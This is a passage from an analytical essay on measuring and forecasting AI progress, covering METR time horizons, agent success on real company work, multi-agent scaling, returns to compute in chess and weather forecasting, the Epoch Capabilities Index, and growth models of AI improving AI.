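An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model also predicts the horizon at other success rates. At 80% success, t/H is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon.

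METR's measurements allow a test. The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments on METR's results. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
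| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

All three models fail more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts from their performance on long ones. For Opus 4.5, the predicted 80% horizon is more than three times too long. The gap may not keep growing, since Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, close to the five or more predicted from its 50% horizon. But these comparisons are between two fitted curves, so part of the gap could come from METR's choice of formula.

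Data from real work show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. In October, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If doubling a task's length squared the success rate, they would have succeeded on 21% of tasks that take four to eight hours, but they succeeded on 35%. For March, the same calculation predicts 5% on the longer tasks, and the agents succeeded on 13%.

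One possible reason is that agents recover from some of their mistakes. Another is that the risk of failure is highest near the start, when an agent can misunderstand the task. If falling risk alone explained Opus 4.5's results, its chance of failing in a given minute would have to be about 70% lower at minute 100 than at minute 10.

Uneven difficulty can produce the same curve without any recovery. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy for an agent and have a half-life of 100 hours, while the others are difficult and have a half-life of one hour. Within each group, the chance of failure per minute is constant. The agent's overall 50% horizon is then 4 hours 54 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes, or 15% as long. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. The ratio is lower here because the agent fails some difficult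 tasks even when they are short and still completes most of the easy ones when they are long.

Running the same tasks repeatedly helps to separate these explanations. GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed another third. If all tasks of the same length were equally risky, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Differences between tasks must therefore explain much of the pattern, although agents may also recover from mistakes.

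The choice of formula matters most to people who need high reliability. At a 99% success rate, the half-life model gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about four minutes, while METR's type of curve, drawn through the two measured points, gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. The AI critic Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has the data to know that.

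### Test tasks and work inside companies

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He points to differences between METR's tasks and real jobs that METR itself acknowledges. In the tasks, a program has to be able to score every result, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent works alone, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake.

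METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. But these objections concern the level of the time horizon more than its growth. If real work were always ten times harder than the tests, the time horizon would be ten times shorter but would grow at the same rate. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach any given length about a year later.

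Ramez Naam, who argued in 2014 that self-improvement is difficult, now argues that the growth rate is wrong too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He compares these figures with an extrapolation of METR's results based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The extrapolated horizon is 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

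Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the field. Naam mentions estimates that someone who knows the field may finish up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, a factor of three or four would remain. The gap also looks larger at an 80% success rate than it would at 50%. OpenAI's agents succeeded on almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon on real work must be a few hours.

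The 50% and 80% horizons may also be growing at different rates. One can fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as three and six hours long. The 50% horizon then rises from about 55 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. Both 80% figures are rough because they are much shorter than the tasks used in the calculation, but they agree with Naam's estimate and his claim of slow progress.

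A company could see such a pattern if some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam has adjusted his OpenAI figure for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools, but the size of that adjustment is uncertain. Researchers may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

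Success depends on the kind of work as much as on its length. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These rates differ too much for a single time horizon to describe any of the tasks well.

METR has also tried measuring the size of a job in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and people do better on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

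Six AI models then started from an already highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5% respectively. These agents were competitive with experts on a small budget, but extra spending on them produced less improvement than the same spending on people would have. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

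### Why a project is more than a sum of tasks

Projects that take years are far beyond these measurements. Some forecasters expect AI to become capable of them quickly, because an agent that can divide up a month's work, notice its mistakes and correct them could keep applying the same skills over a longer project. The software engineer Steve Newman disagrees in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, drawing on two projects he helped lead.

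In 2005 he and two friends built Writely, which later became Google Docs. The first version took them four months, or about one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads, fixed problems as they came up, and didn't worry about the long-term effects of their decisions.

Newman's next company, Scalyr, spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years on a system for analysing the records that large web applications produce. The system ran on thousands of servers, so fixing faults one at a time would never have been enough. The engineers had to find patterns in a month's faults and make one change that would prevent a whole category. When the largest customer left, the team spent months deciding what the company's real advantage was, then several years rebuilding the system around it. Newman thinks the habits that worked for Writely would often have done harm at Scalyr.

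He also argues that the results of a task include what the person learns by doing it. Someone who writes one part of a program learns more about the rest of it, and twenty small surprises may eventually justify changing the whole design. If a company gives each part to a separate agent and deletes the agent's memory afterwards, the company loses that knowledge. This would be a serious problem for systems like MAKER, which solved the Tower of Hanoi by keeping each input short.

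Newman's evidence is one engineer's experience, but older studies of software costs also found that work grows faster than program length. In 1981 Barry Boehm published formulas based on 63 projects. Effort grew as the number of lines of code to the power 1.05 for small teams on familiar problems, and to the power 1.20 for software that had to meet tight technical constraints. A program a thousand times longer would therefore take about 1,400 times as much work in the first case and 4,000 times as much in the second.

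Those increases are mild compared with the exponential running times of hard search problems. They also come from completed projects, built by teams of people who could learn as they worked. Rajiv Banker and Chris Kemerer later qualified the pattern. After examining eight sets of projects in 1989, they concluded that effort per line could fall as small projects grew, but rose as large ones did.

Newman extended METR's trend to forecast when AI could be said to automate software engineering, which he took to mean handling projects of 100 person-years, or about 200,000 hours. The time horizon was then about two hours, so reaching that size would take between 16 and 17 doublings. That put the date around 2035 at seven months per doubling and in the early 2030s at four months. Starting from a time horizon of one working week and 3.6 months per doubling, the same calculation now gives the middle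 of 2030. This extrapolates over more than three orders of magnitude, at a success rate of 50%, and Newman argues that larger projects need different skills. He warns against taking his dates too seriously.

Some important projects are smaller. A reader who does research on language models replied to Newman that projects in the field typically take three or four months and rarely more than nine. On the same trend, models would reach a 50% horizon of three months early in 2028.

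### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI agents have already completed at least one programming project that would once have taken many years. In a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, about 50 agent workflows produced 535,496 lines in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 1,000 per workflow. Writing a new program of that length would take people almost 150 person-years by the lowest estimate from Boehm's formulas.

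A port, however, rewrites existing software in another language or for another kind of system while keeping its behaviour the same. The old code already shows most of what each part should do and how the parts fit together. Bun also had a large collection of tests, so agents could check automatically whether a translated part still worked. With a specification and a way to check the result, many agents can work on different parts at once.

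By METR's definition, such a port is partly many shorter tasks, so its length is little evidence of how an agent would manage a single coherent job of 150 years. The port does show that line count is no longer a good measure of how difficult a program is for AI, and that Newman's objection applies less where the design already exists, because there is less to learn along the way.

Extending a program over many rounds is a harder task. Each new feature has to fit decisions from earlier rounds, and a clumsy decision can make later changes more difficult without necessarily failing any test. Agents may also imitate clumsy decisions, much as language models in Sinha's running-total experiment became less accurate when their history contained errors. An agent can't use tests written for the old features to check whether the new one is what users wanted.

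Like any case report, the port is limited evidence about AI in general. Someone chose a suitable project, and no second team did the same work without agents. A line count also leaves out the hours people spend preparing such a job, supervising it and repairing faults that the tests miss.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Writing code faster helps users only when somebody releases the code. In September 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

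Amdahl's law gives one way to interpret the difference. Suppose writing code becomes 2.8 times faster and everything else in a release takes as long as before. If writing code originally took 36% of the time, releases would rise by 30%. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by at most 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the changes, test them together and deal with users.

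This calculation is only an illustration, because coding activity is not the same as coding speed and 180% is the top of a range. Developers may also put more into each release, or use agents for experiments they never meant to publish. But the explanation matches what some programmers report. One reader of Newman's post wrote that AI produced more than 90% of his code without making him any faster, because typing code had been a small part of his job.

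Changes are likely to queue up at code review. If agents triple the number of proposed changes and each still needs an hour of a senior engineer's attention, the company needs three times as many hours of review. If it doesn't have them, it can review less carefully, let AI do some of the reviewing, or leave changes waiting. The right choice depends on how likely a mistake is to go undetected and how much harm it would do. A port of existing software with thorough tests can be accepted with less human review than a change to a payment system.

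Such a bottleneck may not be permanent. Google's engineers repeatedly redesigned their search system when one part held back the rest, and software companies can reorganise their work around agents in the same way. The 30% figure comes from companies and developers who had used these tools for a short time, so it is a poor guide to what they will achieve after changing how they plan, test and release software.

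### More agents on the same job

Companies can also use more agents instead of better ones. As with computers in a cluster, the benefit depends on how well the job can be divided and how much the agents have to communicate.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured this in controlled experiments that compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and collects the results. In a decentralised team, the agents communicate directly with one another. A hybrid team combines a coordinator with direct communication. The study tested 260 combinations of team, model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. All the teams had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, so that a team could not do better merely by using more compute.

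More capable models did better in every arrangement, but whether a team helped depended on the task. In the study's first version, which covered 180 combinations, a centralised team scored about 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a company's accounts at the same time. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. With a fixed budget, the more agents use for messages, the less they have left for solving the problem.

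The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out speed, which is one reason to use teams. The experiments show which arrangement makes better use of a given amount of compute. A wasteful team could still finish sooner, and a company that wants a result tomorrow may gladly pay ten times as much for it.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight agents. Beyond that, it rose, so total token use grew faster than the number of agents.

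Each agent therefore used the fewest tokens in a team of eight, but a different team size might finish sooner or build a better application. If the work divided perfectly, twice as many agents would each use half as many tokens and the total would stay the same. Instead, use per agent rose in large teams, which shows that they were doing a growing amount of extra work, presumably in part to keep track of one another. The result also applies only to one way of organising agents on one type of project. Bun's port used about 50 workflows, but its parts already had known boundaries, and the existing program settled many questions that a team starting from scratch would have had to discuss.

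Agents can avoid the overhead of cooperating if each attempts the whole task separately and a test picks out an attempt that worked. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten agents would solve 99.9% of tasks between them. METR's finding about GPT-5 suggests a much smaller gain. Suppose that an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest. One attempt at each task would solve half of them, and ten attempts would solve about 67%. Even a million attempts would still solve about 67%, because the remaining tasks need a more capable agent or a different approach.

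## What rising inputs have bought: chess, weather forecasts and AI models

Measurements of AI agents cover only a few years, but records for chess programs and weather forecasts go back half a century or more, long enough to compare the added computing power with the resulting improvement.

Some people conclude from such records that, as a general rule, each doubling of resources brings roughly the same gain in capability. After a year of work on a program, for example, a second year makes a noticeable difference, while one extra day makes almost none. If the rule holds, resources must grow exponentially for capability to rise linearly.

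In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used this pattern to argue against the idea of runaway machine intelligence. In a post for Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, he pointed out that chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had grown exponentially. He found it very plausible that designing better machines follows the same pattern. If so, each doubling of a machine's intelligence would add only a fixed amount to the speed of further progress, and intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

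### Chess and Go

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured the pattern in several fields by fitting a straight line for each field to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

| Field | Yearly growth in computing power | Gain from 10 times the computing power | Variation explained |
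|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957 to 2019 | 38% | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go, since 1990 | 95% | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 51% | 0.33 °F less error | 94% |

A player with a lead of 242 Elo points has an expected score of about 80%. The gains in both games are close to those Zheng and colleagues found for two video games, which were 241 and 224 points per tenfold increase.

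The way chess programs search explains much of the straight line. If a program considers ten moves in each position, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Each further move multiplies the work by ten. A program that could consider only the three best moves in each position could look 12 moves ahead within the same million positions, but each further move would still triple its work.

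The 88% for chess doesn't mean that hardware produced 88% of the progress. Any two quantities that rise steadily for decades will correlate closely, and programmers were improving their methods in the same years. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played as well as the world champion Garry Kasparov, whereas IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to beat him in the 1990s.

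In Go, the choice of method also determined whether extra computing power helped at all. Some early programs relied on hand-written rules and played no better on a faster machine. In 2006 programmers introduced a method that plays out many games from a position and favours the moves that win most often. This method can always use more computing power to play out more games.

### Weather forecasts and chaos

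A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts cut the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Cutting it to one kilometre, with more vertical detail, would take about 2,000 times as much computing power.

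The three-day temperature forecasts of the American weather agency, NOAA, were off by an average of 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. According to the lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted, a seven-day forecast in 2017 had an error of about 5 degrees, smaller than that of a three-day forecast in 1972. The same lines imply that making five-day forecasts as accurate as three-day ones takes about 700 times the computing power, or about 16 years of growth at the historical rate. Satellites and better measurements also contributed to the gains, so computing power alone might have improved forecasts less.

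Weather is hard to forecast partly because the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change the weather completely. Suppose that errors in the measured starting state double every two days. Halving the initial error then gives two more days of useful forecasts, and reducing it a thousandfold gives 20. This is too optimistic, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. To estimate how uncertain a forecast is, they run the model many times from slightly different starting states, which can multiply the computation by 50 to 100.

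The straight line for weather must bend eventually, because if it continued, another billionfold increase in computing power would reduce the error of three-day forecasts to zero, which is impossible with imperfect measurements.

Learned weather models have since greatly reduced the computing needed to produce a forecast. A neural network learns from decades of records how the weather tends to develop, instead of solving physical equations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine, and it was more accurate on most measures than the European centre's conventional model, which runs on a supercomputer. No one could have predicted this from the old relation between computing power and accuracy. However, GraphCast learned from records that conventional models had helped to reconstruct. It also starts from imperfect measurements,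 so chaos still limits its forecasts.

### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

The straight line in chess also depends on the choice of scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Leaving draws aside, a player with three times another's strength wins three games for every one lost. The rating is

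rating = 400 · log₁₀(strength) + constant

so ten times the strength adds 400 points. The 242 points that chess programs gain from ten times the computing power correspond to about four times the strength. Thompson and colleagues found that programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, which means that their strength grew by 24% a year and doubled about every three years. The same games therefore show linear progress in ratings and exponential progress in strength.

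Readers made a similar objection to Felten. He replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that ratings are the more natural measure, partly because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. Those classes show which scale chess players find convenient, but not how the difficulty of designing an AI would rise. The strength scale has problems too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the best chess programs never lose to people, which would make them infinitely better on a scale of winning odds. Much of their advantage comes from avoiding clear mistakes, and it is debatable whether avoiding mistakes should count for almost everything.

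The choice of scale can also create misleading similarities. Thompson and colleagues fitted a power law to chess ratings and got an exponent of 0.05, the same size as Kaplan's exponent for the prediction error of language models. But the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing the predicted result of any game.

Some facts do not depend on the scale used to measure performance, including which of two programs is better, how many years separate them, and how much computing power each needed. These facts are a safer basis for comparing rates of progress than the shape of a curve.

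### Why test scores flatten near 100%

Most AI benchmarks have a maximum score, so their curves must flatten as models approach it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between a model's capability, C, and its score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when its questions are more alike in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals D. The table shows two hypothetical cases with α = 1. In one, capability rises by one unit every year, and in the other, the rate doubles after year 4.

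| Year | Score with steady progress | Score with faster progress after year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | 98% |
| 8 | 98% | 99.97% |

Between years 6 and 8, the score rises by ten points with steady progress and by only two with faster progress. Someone who looked only at the scores could think progress had stalled when it had sped up.

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power at the oil company BP was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate of exploratory drilling, after adjusting for easy sites running out. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, it could rise by that much at most twice in a row.

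Other measures of the same system may have no upper limit. Raising a score from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point but makes the average number of tasks between failures ten times larger. Ord notes that this number could go to infinity without the system becoming infinitely intelligent, because the system would only have stopped failing at that kind of task.

Benchmark scores that level off near 100% are therefore no evidence that ability has stopped growing. A plateau at 60% would be stronger evidence, unless errors in the benchmark's answer key keep models from scoring higher.

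### Intelligence as the logarithm of compute

*Intelligence = log(Compute)*, by the blogger "just a tourist", reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2025 that a model's intelligence grows roughly as the logarithm of the resources used to train it and produce answers, chiefly data and computing power. If Altman is right, every tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence.

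Some people conclude that extreme superintelligence is out of reach. If, as a rough guess, ten times the compute adds 50 IQ points, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more compute, far more than anyone could get from better chips and more power stations.

But an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning. Traditional IQ tests rank people and convert the ranks into scores that follow a bell curve, and no population is large enough for anyone's rank to convert to 1,000. *General capability* points out that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test makers define it that way.

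Scaling laws don't show that the relationship is logarithmic either, because prediction error follows a power law. If accuracy grows with the 20th root of compute, as in the essay from Forethought, three successive tenfold increases in compute raise it from 1 to 1.12, 1.26 and 1.41. These gains are nearly equal, so the power law is hard to distinguish from a logarithm over a few orders of magnitude, though the two would be very different over 18.

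Even if intelligence grows only logarithmically with inputs, equal steps in intelligence can have large effects. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, whether the weaker player is rated 1,000 or 3,000.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its inputs

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale even if they have scores on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores together. The method doesn't use dates or compute, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time.

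Epoch AI gives the scores below in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The last column follows from the others.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The rates in the table depend on which models one picks. Epoch AI, using all the leading models, estimates an increase of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, about 90% faster than before.

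The ECI is a logarithmic measure, like an Elo rating, because equal steps in capability multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Ho and colleagues found that capability correlates strongly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a linear rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. If hours were the right scale for capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

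The 2024 speed-up may be partly an effect of the tests. *General capability* points out that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and that the ECI assumes every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. If newer benchmarks don't, a change in the tests can be mistaken for a change in the models. The time horizon could have a similar flaw, so the two measures don't fully confirm each other.

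Inputs have grown much faster than the index. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power for AI grows about 3.75-fold a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest operational site at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

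The cost of a given capability can fall while the cost of the best model rises. Suppose algorithms become 3 times as efficient every year and computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold. Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $1 million in three years. If spending on the largest training runs starts at $100 million and grows 2.5-fold every year, the best model will cost about $1.6 billion by then. In chess, the cost of the leading machines peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, because programs no longer needed a supercomputer to beat everyone.

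None of this shows how much of the ECI's rise came from compute. Developers also found better methods, collected better data and hired more researchers, and good results attracted more money for computers. Dividing ECI points by dollars would therefore give an average for the whole period, not the gain from the next dollar.

### Forecasts of stalls and of explosions

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. It took 19 years. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA code published a 129-digit number and estimated that finding its factors would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers found them in 1994, using faster computers and, more importantly, much better methods. Both forecasts relied on the methods of their time.

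*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post from around 2023, predicted that AI would "quite soon" run into limits on compute, algorithms and data. It argued that if developers had already trained on 10% of all books and web pages, the other 90% would bring only small improvements, and that AI couldn't practise in simulations of the real world as it had in Go. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems has since partly overcome these limits on data and practice, and the ECI has risen faster since 2024 than before. The post's argument still applies to work that needs slow experiments or can't be checked automatically. Its central claim, that AI won't take off explosively, remains untested.

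Some forecasts of limits have held up better. Felten predicted that chess ratings would level off near 3,600 within a few years, because no one can play better than perfectly. A player who makes no mistakes in half of its games would at least draw those games against a perfect opponent and so score at least 25%, which puts perfect play no more than about 200 points higher. The best program was rated about 3,400 when he wrote and 3,547 in July 2021. Tournaments between leading programs now start from unbalanced positions because too many games from the normal starting position end in draws, which suggests that the ceiling is near.

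Forecasts of acceleration have failed too. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted two thousand years of population estimates to a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade, and that date has passed with just over eight billion people alive. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

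*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. When the group later graded its forecasts, it found that progress had been slower than in the scenario. It was still fast by historical standards, so this record supports neither the people who expected a stall nor those who expected the scenario's pace.

These examples are not a fair sample, because people remember spectacular mistakes. They don't show whether forecasts of stalls fail more often than forecasts of explosive growth.

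### How long inputs can keep growing

Thompson and colleagues warned in 2022 that progress in many fields would slow as chips stopped getting cheaper so quickly. AI developers have so far made up for this by spending more, but their spending can't grow at its present rate for long. If the four companies' capital spending rose by 77% every year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of current annual US GDP. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build.

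Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards. He argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that much of its benefit comes from longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive. Reinforcement learning also works mainly on tasks with checkable answers. He allows for some further gains from larger models and from computers that companies have already ordered.

One reply is that the resources needed for a given amount of progress also change. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work that leaves out many details of how developers carry it out. Better hardware and software can therefore make that work less demanding in practice, even if the law stays the same. A commenter under *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* adds that people learn from far less data than language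 models do, and concludes that much more efficient methods must exist. The post's author replies that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance.

A calculation shows how much depends on these methods. It assumes that the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute now grows 3.75-fold a year, and efficiency is again assumed to grow threefold. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, and the ECI would rise by about 9 points a year instead of 14 or 15. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute, because most improvements help only at larger scale, the ECI would rise by about 4 or 5 points a year.

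## Models of AI improving AI

The forecasts so far take the rate of algorithmic progress as given, for example a threefold gain in efficiency every year. If AI systems do the research, that rate depends on how capable they are, and better systems could bring the next improvements sooner. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. Ord quotes I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine surpassing people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

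Good's argument leaves out how hard the next machine is to design. If that difficulty rises faster than research ability, each improvement takes longer than the last, even when AI does all the work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made this comparison the subject of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013. He asked how much more capable a mind becomes by using its existing abilities to improve itself. Part of his evidence was that human ancestors' brains kept growing and becoming more useful, apparently without increasingly strong natural selection. This suggests that returns did not fall steeply over that range.

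The AI researcher François Chollet disagreed in 2017, arguing that a person's ability depends on their surroundings and culture as well as their brain, so a better brain alone achieves little. He also pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet in his view it progresses only linearly while the resources going into it grow exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that scientists' brains have hardly changed over the history of science, so that history is weak evidence about researchers who become more intelligent.

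The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas get harder to find, that slow steps hold back fast ones, and that growth runs into physical limits. One of his examples is computer chips, where keeping up with Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

The chip example shows that research gets harder, but not that it gets harder too fast for a feedback loop. The eighteen-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold, or 20 doublings. If transistors could have done the research, their numbers would have grown much faster than the effort needed.

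### The growth model

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research effort. Then

increase in A per year = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the yearly growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β), so for a fixed team, growth slows as A rises.

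Now suppose that AI supplies all the research effort and runs on a fixed amount of compute, C. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so L = C·A. The growth rate becomes

δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows, and if they are equal, growth is exponential. Acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues while compute, human labour and other outside inputs stay fixed.

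If λ is 0.5, the extra AI labour from each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41%. If β is 0.4, the greater difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by 24%, so growth becomes 7% faster overall. If β is 0.6, that difficulty lowers it by 34%, and growth becomes 7% slower. The table shows how long each thousandfold increase takes if the first doubling takes six months.

| Increase in efficiency | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 |
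|---|---|---|---|
| First thousandfold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7.0 years |
| Second thousandfold | 1.9 years | 5 years | 13.9 years |
| Third thousandfold | 0.9 years | 5 years | 27.9 years |

With β = 0.4, the times shrink so quickly that efficiency reaches infinity after seven and a half years. With β = 0.6, progress slows but never stops, unlike in Ramez Naam's 2014 example, because researchers can build on everything their predecessors found.

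Papers use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the total power of A once AI supplies the labour, which is 1 + λ − β. Other researchers use it for λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both quantities pass 1 when λ passes β. In the example with β = 0.4, Ord's r is 1.1 and the ratio λ/β is 1.25. Progress can accelerate more or less strongly for the same ratio. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the ratio is also 1.25, but each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, compared with 7% in the earlier example.

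The ratio λ/β is useful because researchers can estimate it from history. If efficiency grew at a steady rate, rising research effort must have just offset rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

### Estimates from past progress

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use this ratio to argue that the condition for acceleration probably holds. They imagine an AI that can do every task in AI research, running on a fixed stock of computers. In their simplest example, one copy of the AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same computers can run two copies. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, each doubling takes longer than the last (2, 3 and 4.5 months). If they take three and 4.5 papers instead, each doubling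 takes less time (2, 1.5 and 1.1 months).

They collected estimates of the ratio for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

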